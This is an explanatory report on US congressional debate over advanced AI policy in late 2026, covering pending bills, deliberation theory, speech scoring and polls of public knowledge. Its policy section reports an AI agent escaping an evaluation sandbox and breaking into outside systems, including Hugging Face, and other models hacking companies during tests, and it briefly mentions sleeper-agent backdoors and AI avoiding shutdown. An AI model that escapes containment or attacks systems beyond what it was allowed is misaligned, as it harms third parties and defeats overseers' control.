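# Incentives, partisanship and the quality of public debate about AGI policy in the United States

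## What is Congress being asked to decide about advanced AI?

In the United States, state laws, executive orders and voluntary agreements govern how companies build, test and release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Congress has not yet passed a statute for these systems, but it is considering several bills. It is doing so while most voters know little about the technology, experts disagree about its dangers, and companies with money at stake fund election campaigns. Whether legislators can decide well under these conditions depends partly on what they have to decide, and the first difficulty is the vocabulary.

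### Models, AGI and superintelligence

An AI model is a program that engineers train instead of writing line by line. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples and goals its developers set. A company can use a model to build products such as a chatbot or an agent, which is software that uses the model to carry out a task over many steps with little or no supervision. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them.

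A law needs a more precise test than "most capable", and drafters usually use scale or cost. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers only developers who train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, also in the House, sets financial thresholds. It covers a system only if training costs over $100 million in computing and, where the operator offers the system to others, the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Officials can check these numbers far more easily than they can measure ability, but a cheaper model with the same abilities escapes the law.

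Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead requires an AI to match the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult's mind across ten areas of ability taken from the psychology of human intelligence. A system that does most office work better than the staff but cannot remember last week's conversation might well count as AGI under OpenAI's charter. It would fail the 2025 definition because storing long-term memories is one of the ten areas. If a system had the all-round ability of a good graduate but professionals still outperformed it at their jobs, it would meet the 2025 definition but not OpenAI's. So when one witness tells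 a committee that AGI has arrived and another says it is years away, they may still agree about what current systems can do.

"Superintelligence" usually means AI that exceeds human-level intelligence, but politicians have recently used the word more broadly. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Their summary, as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", so the ban would also cover AGI. Later that month President Trump signed an executive order that directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it used to write "Artificial Intelligence", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, so the phrase can now refer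 to any AI in a federal document, including a spam filter.

### The decisions

Frontier models in late 2026 solve complex, multistep problems on their own at an expert level and write their own internal code, according to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). They have also carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. In the best-known case, in July, OpenAI was evaluating an agent inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. The agent, which ran on two OpenAI models, including an unreleased prototype, got out and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off for the evaluation, and that nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic,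 the maker of the Claude models, disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests.

Those events made several choices that Congress already faced more pressing. One is whether to require someone outside the company to test a model before release, which is not required now. An executive order of early June only invites developers to submit models for government review, up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Several bills would make testing compulsory. They differ over whether government staff or licensed private bodies should do the testing, and over whether it should be tied to release, since the agent that broke into Hugging Face was not a released product.

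The executive branch has already exercised something close to a power to block AI models, without an AI statute. In June the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public access. It lifted the controls at the end of the month, after a bipartisan group of lawmakers had demanded to know their legal basis. Congress therefore has to decide whether such a power should exist, what evidence an official would need to stop a model, and how a company could contest the order.

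Most proposals include incident reporting, but defining an incident is difficult. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the July breach of Hugging Face. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and it excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means staging attacks to find weaknesses). Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the July breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under the bill's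 wording.

Congress is also being asked to decide who is liable when an AI agent does damage that no person ordered. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has a discussion draft called the CLAIM Act that would let victims bring a federal action against the developer when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person, according to the National Law Review. Such a rule applies after harm has occurred, so officials don't have to predict which models are dangerous, but it does little about harm too large for any company to pay for.

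Congress must also decide how far federal law should override, or "preempt", state laws on AI. A federal "ceiling" would bar states from setting stricter rules than Congress does, while a "floor" would allow them to. Industry groups and state governments have fought over preemption since 2025.

The newest choice is how fast AI development should go. Companies now use models to help build the next models, and the extreme form of this is called recursive self-improvement. On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. He rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Casar answered the same night that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans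 to control". Common Dreams covered the exchange in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In September, Trump had called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

### How a bill becomes law, and why most do not

A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and it goes to the committee with jurisdiction over the subject. If the committee chair never schedules it, the bill usually dies there. If the committee approves it, the chamber's majority leaders decide whether the full chamber votes on it. Both chambers must pass the same text. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed by the end must be reintroduced in the next one. The current Congress, the 119th, ends in early January 2027.

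In the Senate, a minority can block most bills by keeping debate from ending, a tactic known as the filibuster. It takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would direct state regulators to consider making large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked the bill on a 57–43 vote, three short of the 60 needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

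Broad AI bills run into trouble early because AI touches so many subjects. On June 4 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors broke it up. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. By mid-September none had reached the House floor. The safety rules for frontier models went to a different committee as the FRONTIER Act, where Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing and called the process "frustratingly slow."

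Large bills do pass sometimes, such as the overhaul of environmental permitting that Trump signed on December 3. Even on this bill, a few negotiators did most of the bargaining. Committee leaders from both parties negotiated throughout the two-year Congress, published a compromise on September 30, rewrote it during the election recess, and won a 73–25 Senate vote to advance it on November 9. Senators filed more than 170 further amendments, but none came to a vote because senators could not agree on terms for voting on them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 62–33. House leaders allowed no amendments, so members could only accept or reject the final text, which they approved 249–176, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026).

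The other route is for congressional leaders to attach an AI provision to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defense authorization or the bills that fund the government. Members who would reject the provision alone may then vote for the package, and a president who opposes the provision has to veto the whole bill to stop it. However, a provision in a bill of many hundreds of pages may get very little debate.

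### The law in December 2026

With no federal statute, the binding rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks (written plans for finding and managing severe risks) and to report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Tam's survey of emerging frontier AI safety requirements, Illinois goes further, requiring annual independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut requires only internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. None of these laws requires a company to get approval before releasing a model.

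On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to set up internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including its ability to hack or to help with biological and chemical weapons. Under the accord, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the findings and ensures that the company fixes any problems. Trump called the pact "morally binding". It has no penalties, and it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The signatories accepted that it may one day "make sense to codify these steps into laws or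 regulations".

The White House task force on the subject then gave the companies until December 31 to hire their outside auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Missing the date would not be illegal, but it would break a public promise to the president, which may harm the company.

### Three federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed three broad bills that would replace voluntary promises with legal duties. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table gives the main differences as of December 4, 2026.

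| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Stage | Revision of a bill introduced in July | Introduced in December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
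| Main control | Oversight without binding federal safety standards | License: approval before release | Government safety standards; Commerce may block release |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with two more members from each party. That version would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision of November 19 would instead make the federal duties a minimum that states could exceed. Obernolte is still talking with her but has not yet put his name to the revision.

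The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The June draft did not require a single incident, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes, though the state laws do. Under the July wording, a model that helped criminals take $10 million from each of 200 companies in separate attacks would not meet the threshold, even though it contributed to $2 billion in losses.

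Schiff's MONITOR Act would, in effect, write into law the administration's informal vetting of models before release. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them, which addresses the problem of the unreleased agent. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office, limit how fast capabilities may grow and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read that as authority to forbid fully automated AI research. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills, has stressed more modest aims, including clear rules, an outside check on the companies' work, and room for Utah to set its own safeguards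 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

All three will almost certainly have to start over in the new Congress, when Democrats take control of both houses with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills get a vote, but they will be four votes short of ending a filibuster. Trump, whose administration has opposed binding safety mandates, can veto bills until January 2029. If every member votes, Democrats will be 11 senators and up to 31 representatives short of overriding him. They also disagree among themselves about licensing and liability, and according to the National Law Review, hearings and narrower measures will probably come before any comprehensive law.

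If the SAFE AI Act became law, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Trump signed the bill in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029, the month he leaves office.

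## What would a healthy policy debate require?

Nobody will know for years whether any of these bills would make AI safer. If Congress licenses frontier models and no catastrophe follows, supporters will credit the license, and opponents will reply that there was never much danger. Even a clear outcome reveals little about whether the decision was sound. Suppose a law leaves a 10 percent chance of a disaster that a better law would have prevented at little extra cost. The disaster will probably not happen, and the legislators who chose the worse law will look sensible when they were only lucky. A decision is sound if legislators reasoned well from the evidence available at the time, and it can still turn out badly.

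Congress has the same difficulty with climate change and education. *Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee 2026) points out that a policy's results may take decades to appear, and that people with different values will judge them differently. It is easier to judge how lawmakers went about the work, because observers can do that without waiting for the results. A committee can hold careful hearings and still get the answer wrong, and researchers have not settled whether better discussion leads to better policy. But a legislature that checks its facts and listens to objections removes some common causes of error.

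### What theorists ask of a debate

Political theorists use "deliberation" to mean discussion in which people give reasons, answer objections and may change their minds before a decision. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the most influential account of it. He starts from the principle that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could accept its consequences, including the foreseeable bad ones. People discover which rules meet this standard by arguing about them. Anyone may make or challenge a claim, and whoever makes one must give the others a reason for it. Only what Habermas called the "forceless force of the better argument" should influence the outcome, not threats, money or rank.

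Habermas knew that real politics falls short of this and meant it as an ideal for judging actual debates. In his view, as Daniel Gaus explains, a decision gets its quality from an open and inclusive process in which people try to understand one another, even though they hardly ever reach full agreement. Habermas did not assume that a correct answer exists before the debate.

In *Making Deliberative Democracy Practical*, the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin defines deliberation as weighing reasons together under good conditions. Elsewhere he lists five such conditions. Participants need reasonably accurate information. Each side has to answer the other's arguments, which Fishkin calls substantive balance. The discussion must include people who hold the main positions found among the public. Participants must weigh the arguments sincerely and judge each one on its merits, whoever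 makes it. All five conditions are matters of degree. Fishkin builds them into deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens studies and discusses an issue.

Congress meets these conditions unevenly. Elections give most major positions some representation, but a member who sincerely weighs the arguments may still feel bound to vote with the party. Letting voters decide directly might not help. Democracies have given the public more direct say through referendums and primaries, and Fishkin and Luskin (2005) argue that decisions now involve less deliberation.

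No single forum has to satisfy every condition. Jane Mansbridge and colleagues argued in 2012 that observers should judge the whole system of legislatures, agencies, media and everyday conversation by how well it performs three functions. The epistemic function is to base opinions and decisions on facts and good reasons, the ethical function is to foster mutual respect, and the democratic function is to include people and their views on equal terms. A lobbyist's one-sided briefing may therefore do no harm if someone rebuts it before the vote. It also follows that a hearing, however courteous and well informed, achieves little if party leaders have already settled the bill's contents.

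Peter Stone thinks inclusion doesn't fully explain what makes deliberation democratic. He notes that people who object to panels of randomly chosen citizens are appealing to popular sovereignty, the right of the people as a whole to rule. Even a perfectly balanced panel on AI would have no authority to ban superintelligence.

### How researchers score a speech

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) turned Habermas's rules into a scoring method called the Discourse Quality Index. Coders go through a debate speech by speech, counting each interruption as a speech. They skip any speech that doesn't contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what should or should not be done, and score the rest in seven categories.

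Two of the researchers who created the index tested it on a 1998 debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons. They rated 56 speeches separately and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5 percent. They agreed only 73 percent of the time on how well a speaker had justified a demand, the category closest to the quality of the argument.

For example, on June 25, 2025, a House committee on competition with China questioned three witnesses about AI. Congress was then debating a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked how AI would fare without a moratorium (U.S. Congress, 2025). Coders using this method would skip his question because he proposed nothing himself.

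Mark Beall, a witness who had warned of a race to superintelligence, called the question tough. He said that thousands of state bills would slow American companies in the race with China, but that polls showed Americans wanted federal guardrails. He favored federal rules combined with preemption of state laws. He also said that sensible rules now could prevent the kind of accident that, in his view, had led to the overregulation of nuclear power.

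Representative Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, also wanted federal guardrails. But if Congress took away the states' power to regulate, he said, it would lose the chance to learn from what they tried. He invited Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, to comment. Clark said that a federal framework would be ideal, but that very powerful systems were only years away and states should keep the option to act until Congress did. A coder might score the three speeches like this:

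| Category | Codes | Beall | Moulton | Clark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0 = others disrupt the speaker; 1 = normal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 = no reason; 1 = a reason with no clear link to the demand; 2 = one complete argument; 3 = two or more | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Content of justification | 0 = group interests; 1 = neutral; 2a = good of the greatest number; 2b = good of the worst-off (0 can go with 2a or 2b) | 0, 2a | 0, 2a | 1 |
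| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0 = only negative remarks; 1 = implicit; 2 = explicit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for others' demands | Same codes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 = ignored; 1 = mentioned but disparaged; 2 = neutral; 3 = valued | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Constructive politics | 0 = holds position; 1 = compromise that belongs to another debate; 2 = compromise on the matter at hand | 1 | 0 | 2 |

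Beall gets a 3 for justification because he tied each half of his proposal to a result: preemption would spare companies many conflicting laws, and federal rules would prevent an accident and the backlash after it. He also gets a 3 for counterarguments because he granted that both sides had a point, though a stricter coder might call his tone neutral and give a 2. His compromise gets only a 1 because the moratorium before Congress came with no federal safety rules. Moulton and Clark ignored his warning that thousands of state laws would slow companies down, so each gets a 0 for counterarguments. Clark's suggestion does fit the question Congress faced, so it gets a 2.

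All three get full marks for participation. A few minutes later, Moulton's time ended just as Beall turned to superintelligence, but the rules do not count running out of time as an interruption.

Steenbergen and colleagues calculated a single score by adding the level of justification, respect for groups, and one point for any appeal to the common good. Beall gets 5 out of 6, Moulton 4 and Clark 3, against an average of just under 4 in the Commons. Clark comes last despite offering the most usable compromise, because the score leaves compromise out. Steenbergen's team had dropped that category after finding no attempt at compromise in any of the 56 Commons speeches. Beall's 5 doesn't mean that the speech was good, because researchers have no agreed threshold for high or low quality, as Bächtiger and Lindell note. The scores are useful only for comparing speeches or debates.

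Under these codes, a polite phrase can also score higher than a real answer. A month earlier, another House panel had argued about the same moratorium in a hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). Trahan conceded that a patchwork of state laws was bad for innovation, then accused Republicans of trying to deceive the public. Her concession alone would earn the top code for respecting counterarguments. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said critics had "incorrectly claimed" that a moratorium would leave consumers unprotected, then named the consumer-protection and civil rights laws that would still apply. The word "incorrectly" is enough to lower his score to 1, even though he answered the objection.

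Coders do not check whether a claim is true, and they do not code sincerity because they cannot observe it. At the June hearing, Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether focusing on safety would slow the United States down. Clark compared AI to cars, which sell better with airbags and seat belts, and said Anthropic had seen no trade-off so far. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, largely agreed about present systems but expected real trade-offs later, and accused Clark of holding back what Anthropic knows about the dangers. Coders would give Clark's answer the same codes whether or not that accusation is fair.

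### Six tests of a policy debate

The index measures how legislators talk. Anyone judging whether Congress decided well also needs to know whether the facts were right, who had a say, and what will happen if the law fails. The six tests below combine the theorists' standards with those practical concerns.

| Test | Evidence that a debate meets it | Evidence that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate shared facts | Opponents accept the same account of what current models do and what the bill says, and correct their errors | Members repeat a claim after good evidence has refuted it, or companies keep the key evidence to themselves |
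| Real alternatives considered | Members compare the costs and benefits of several workable policies, including leaving the law alone | Leaders present one text and allow no other |
| Objections answered | Sponsors rebut the strongest objection or change the bill to meet it | Sponsors ignore the objection or attack the critic's motives |
| Affected interests heard | People who would bear the costs or risks testify or negotiate, and sponsors respond to them | Only groups with money or connections get access |
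| Freedom to change position | Individual members move in different directions and cite evidence for it | Members move as a bloc when their leader does, or suffer for breaking ranks |
| Decisions open to revision | The law requires officials to collect data and review the rules by a set date | Nobody has the information or the authority to correct a mistake in time |

Most of the list comes from Fishkin's conditions. The test of shared facts comes from his demand for accurate information. Substantive balance requires both alternatives and answers to objections, and people can weigh arguments sincerely only if they are free to change position. The test of affected interests comes from Habermas's principle that a rule must be acceptable to everyone it affects. Revision has less support in these texts, but it is on the list because legislators need a way to correct laws whose results they cannot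 foresee, and because voters do not really rule if they are not allowed to overturn a decision.

Changes of position are hard to interpret, because a whole group can shift without anyone reconsidering much. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) used Kendall's tau to measure how much participants' positions changed relative to one another in two large online deliberative polls. To calculate tau, a researcher takes every pair of participants and checks which of the two supported a proposal more strongly before and after the discussion. Tau is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that swapped, divided by the total number of pairs. If everyone moves two points toward support, tau stays at 1. It falls when skeptics become supporters and supporters become skeptics.

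People who had deliberated showed more reshuffling of opinions than a control group on 97 percent of the questions in one poll and 93 percent in the other. The equivalent in Congress would be members of both parties crossing party lines for stated reasons, rather than a whole party reversing its position overnight.

Some of the tests conflict. Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision making* describes a study of 4,488 speeches in the German, Swiss and American legislatures, and lists secrecy and weak party discipline among the conditions under which discussion is best. Legislators who bargain in private can change their minds without embarrassment, but the public cannot see whose objections they dismissed. Judging private talks fairly therefore requires knowing who took part and whether the negotiators later explained the result.

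Revision can also go too far, and a law can be open to correction without being reversed after every election. Democrats created a set of clean-energy tax credits in 2022, and Republicans moved to dismantle many of them in 2025, after businesses and consumers had spent billions of dollars relying on them.

### The case against these standards

Lynn Sanders argued in 1997 that deliberation favors people who already have status. Those who speak in the calm, general style that theorists admire are more likely to be white, male and well educated, and listeners may discount what others say even when they get a turn. Iris Marion Young made a related argument that stories, rhetoric and other ways of speaking should count as political argument. The Discourse Quality Index is open to this criticism because a speaker who supports a demand only with illustrations scores at most 1 for justification.

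In a recent experiment, a pushy manner helped AI agents get heard. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran nearly 6,000 discussions in which agents, each standing in for an invented person, divided a budget among AI safety priorities. Although the agents met under aliases, with no faces or accents to judge them by, they had more influence on the final budget when their instructions told them to write longer messages or to cooperate less. Telling them to be more analytical made no significant difference.

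More encouragingly, Goyal and colleagues found that opinion among students at American colleges moved toward the side that drew more support in discussion, and moved further where speakers had justified their views. Their scoring counted examples and anecdotes as justification, much as Young would want. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that the reasons changed anyone's mind.

The test of affected interests partly answers this objection, because personal testimony counts and an observer can check who was missing. The four witnesses at the May 2025 hearing came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a venture capital firm, R Street and the AI Now Institute, which criticizes the industry. State attorneys general and legislators, whose laws the moratorium would have blocked, sent letters for the record but did not testify.

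Ian Shapiro, a Yale political scientist, objected more bluntly in 1999 that politics is about interests and power. A company that opposes liability for its agents' actions may understand the bill well. It stands to lose money, and further discussion gives it more time to lobby. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson reply in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that deliberative democracy allows bargaining, as long as people justify its use at some point in a deliberative process. So legislators may trade votes if they can defend the practice with reasons others could accept. This answers the charge of naivety but gives the weaker side no extra leverage, because showing through the six tests that a deal was indefensible doesn't give anyone the power to stop it.

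Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that reasons have much influence on voters' opinions, even when the voters have nothing to gain. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016) they argue that most people choose a party out of loyalty to a social group and then adopt the party's opinions. If so, a lively public debate on AI could consist largely of people repeating their party's positions. This is a strong reason not to treat public agreement as proof of good deliberation. Their argument applies less to the tests that concern legislators, who have staff, can call witnesses and must vote on the record. How far party loyalty already shapes opinion on AI, and whether citizens reason differently in a deliberative poll, are empirical questions.

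Curry and Lee offer a different defense of Congress, which they think already solves problems through ordinary bipartisan bargaining. Over the past 50 years, the average bill that became law won 77 votes in the Senate and 78 percent of the House. They also followed 312 priorities that majority parties announced between 1985 and 2024. Of the 152 that became law, only 14 percent passed without significant support from the minority, and in more than half of the cases the majority gave up something contentious to win that support. On this evidence, Congress needs negotiators with room to make concessions more than it needs seminar-style discussion. But the remaining 160 priorities, just over half, produced no law, and Curry and Lee say that broad agreement does not guarantee a well-designed policy.

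Their own cases include two different kinds of bargain. In March 2020 the parties settled the main pandemic relief bill largely by adding each other's priorities, which raised its size from $1 trillion to $2.2 trillion. Two years later a group of senators rewrote the rules for counting presidential electoral votes by narrowing the subject. Critics said the draft gave governors too much power over certifying results, so the negotiators consulted legal scholars and made clear in the text that candidates could challenge a governor's decision in court. No significant controversy remained when the reform passed in a year-end spending package. That bargain would do well on most of the six tests, even though it was part of a must-pass bill.

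Bächtiger and Beste suggest asking when and where a democracy needs high-quality deliberation, rather than saying, as political scientists often do, that politicians do not want to deliberate and citizens are unable to. Negotiators can often settle a budget without much deliberation, because they can meet in the middle when they disagree about an amount. Meeting in the middle is riskier with technical safety rules. Clark told the June 2025 hearing that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check a single model for a "sleeper agent", hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. If one party wanted a month of testing and the other wanted none, both could support two weeks, but that might not be long enough to find anything.

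## How much do Americans know about advanced AI, and can polls guide legislators?

A legislator can commission a poll on whether voters want a month of AI safety testing, two weeks or none. How much weight the results deserve depends on what the respondents know about AI and how the pollster asked the question.

### What people know

Almost every American adult has heard of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, surveyed 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, for the Pew Research Center, which is nonpartisan and takes no position on AI policy. In the survey, 48 percent said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI, up from 26 percent in 2022, and another 48 percent said "a little". About three in ten named chatbots as the technology that first comes to mind, and 8 percent named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. About half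 of adults did not use chatbots.

People can have heard of AI without knowing how it works. The Searchlight Institute, a think tank that looks for popular positions for Democrats to take, worked with the polling firm Tavern Research to survey 2,301 adults in August 2025, and released the data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalyzed the answers to four factual questions.

| Question | Right answer | Most popular wrong answer |
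|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games, or control robots: 5% each |
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote down rules: 33% |
| What does it do when it answers a question? | Guesses which words should come next: 28% | Looks up the exact answer in a database: 45% |
| What is a "hallucination"? | The AI makes something up: 51% | The AI creates images in its mind: 21% |

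People do not seem to learn how chatbots work by using them. Among regular users, 27 percent knew that a chatbot predicts words and 44 percent thought it looked the answer up, almost the same shares as among everyone else. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans on April 7 for a series recorded at an AI industry conference. Only 34 percent of respondents, and 41 percent of daily users, knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model".

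Some of these mistakes matter more for policy than others. People can have a sensible view on who should pay when an AI agent does damage without knowing what LLM stands for. The belief that programmers write the rules is more serious, because it implies that a company could find the faulty rule and delete it. Developers cannot do that with a trained model, which is much of the reason to test it. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so "looks it up" is partly right. Even the correct answer is limited, since someone who knows only that a chatbot guesses words is unlikely to expect an agent to break into another company's systems.

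Americans are also unsure whether the United States or China leads in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from June 22 to 28. In it, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent were not sure. The strongest publicly available models are American, but "developing AI" could also include robots or how quickly factories adopt them.

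Seven months earlier, a different poll had found nearly the opposite. *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from the technology trade group TechNet, surveyed 1,978 registered voters from November 22 to 24. Forty-eight percent said the United States was leading the race in "development and implementation", and 25 percent said China. A difference this large suggests that many people had no settled belief, although opinion may have shifted between the polls and registered voters differ from adults in general.

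The Future of Life Institute has tried to link knowledge of AI with policy views. It campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI and called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, so it has an interest in showing that informed people agree with it. Its survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), polled 2,000 adults from September 29 to October 5. Respondents said which abilities on a list AI already has. The pollsters put people with 12 to 16 correct answers in a high-knowledge group (24 percent of the sample) and those with seven or fewer in a low-knowledge group (15 percent).

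They then described "expert-level AI", which is close to AGI as most people use the term. In the high group, 71 percent said that companies should never develop it, or should do so only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe, compared with 45 percent in the low group. For "superhuman AI", the figures were 72 and 49 percent.

The quiz's design may explain part of that gap. It marks as correct the answers that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Researchers have seen both in tests, but people who worry about AI are more likely to have read about them, so the quiz partly measures worry. Self-rated knowledge showed the opposite pattern: 46 percent of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, compared with 39 percent of those who scored low on the quiz.

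### Why most voters will not study AI policy

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that voters have little reason to spend time studying policy, because one vote almost never changes the result. Economists call staying uninformed for this reason rational ignorance. A voter who does so may be clever and conscientious.

Suppose a voter in a close House district would need 20 hours to understand the main AI bills, and she values her time at $15 an hour. Reading would cost her $300. It benefits her only if four things come together, and the numbers here are invented but fairly generous:

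- Her vote decides the race: 1 chance in 100,000.
- Her representative's vote decides which law passes: 1 in 20.
- Reading corrects a vote that she would otherwise have cast for the wrong candidate: 1 in 10.
- The better law is worth $10,000 to her.

Multiplying the three chances gives 1 in 20 million. Her expected gain is $10,000 divided by 20 million, or one-twentieth of a cent, and the reading costs 600,000 times that. If the combined chance were a hundred times higher, her expected gain would still be only five cents.

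The result changes if she cares about other people. If the better law is worth $100 to each of 340 million Americans, the total benefit is $34 billion. Dividing that by 20 million gives $1,700, well above the $300 cost. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan have used the same reasoning to explain why people vote. The argument is especially strong for a technology that might cause a catastrophe, because a better law could then be worth far more than $100 per person.

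But a public-spirited voter has other subjects to read about, and most people who set aside 20 hours for politics will not spend them on the definition of a catastrophic risk. Navigator Research, a project that advises progressives, reported in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 21 percent of the Americans it polled put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, while 61 percent chose inflation and the cost of living.

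### Do the mistakes cancel out?

Widespread ignorance need not lead to bad collective decisions. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that public opinion as a whole can be stable and sensible even when most individuals know little. If uninformed people make random mistakes, those mistakes cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people vote on two AI bills. If 100 have studied the bills and support the better one, and the other 900 guess and split about evenly, the better bill wins by about 550 to 450, just as it would have won if only the informed had voted.

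The argument fails if the uninformed tend to make the same mistake. If 540 of the 900 prefer the worse bill, it wins by 540 to 460. The worse bill wins whenever more than 500 of them prefer it, so a fairly modest lean among the uninformed is enough to outvote the informed.

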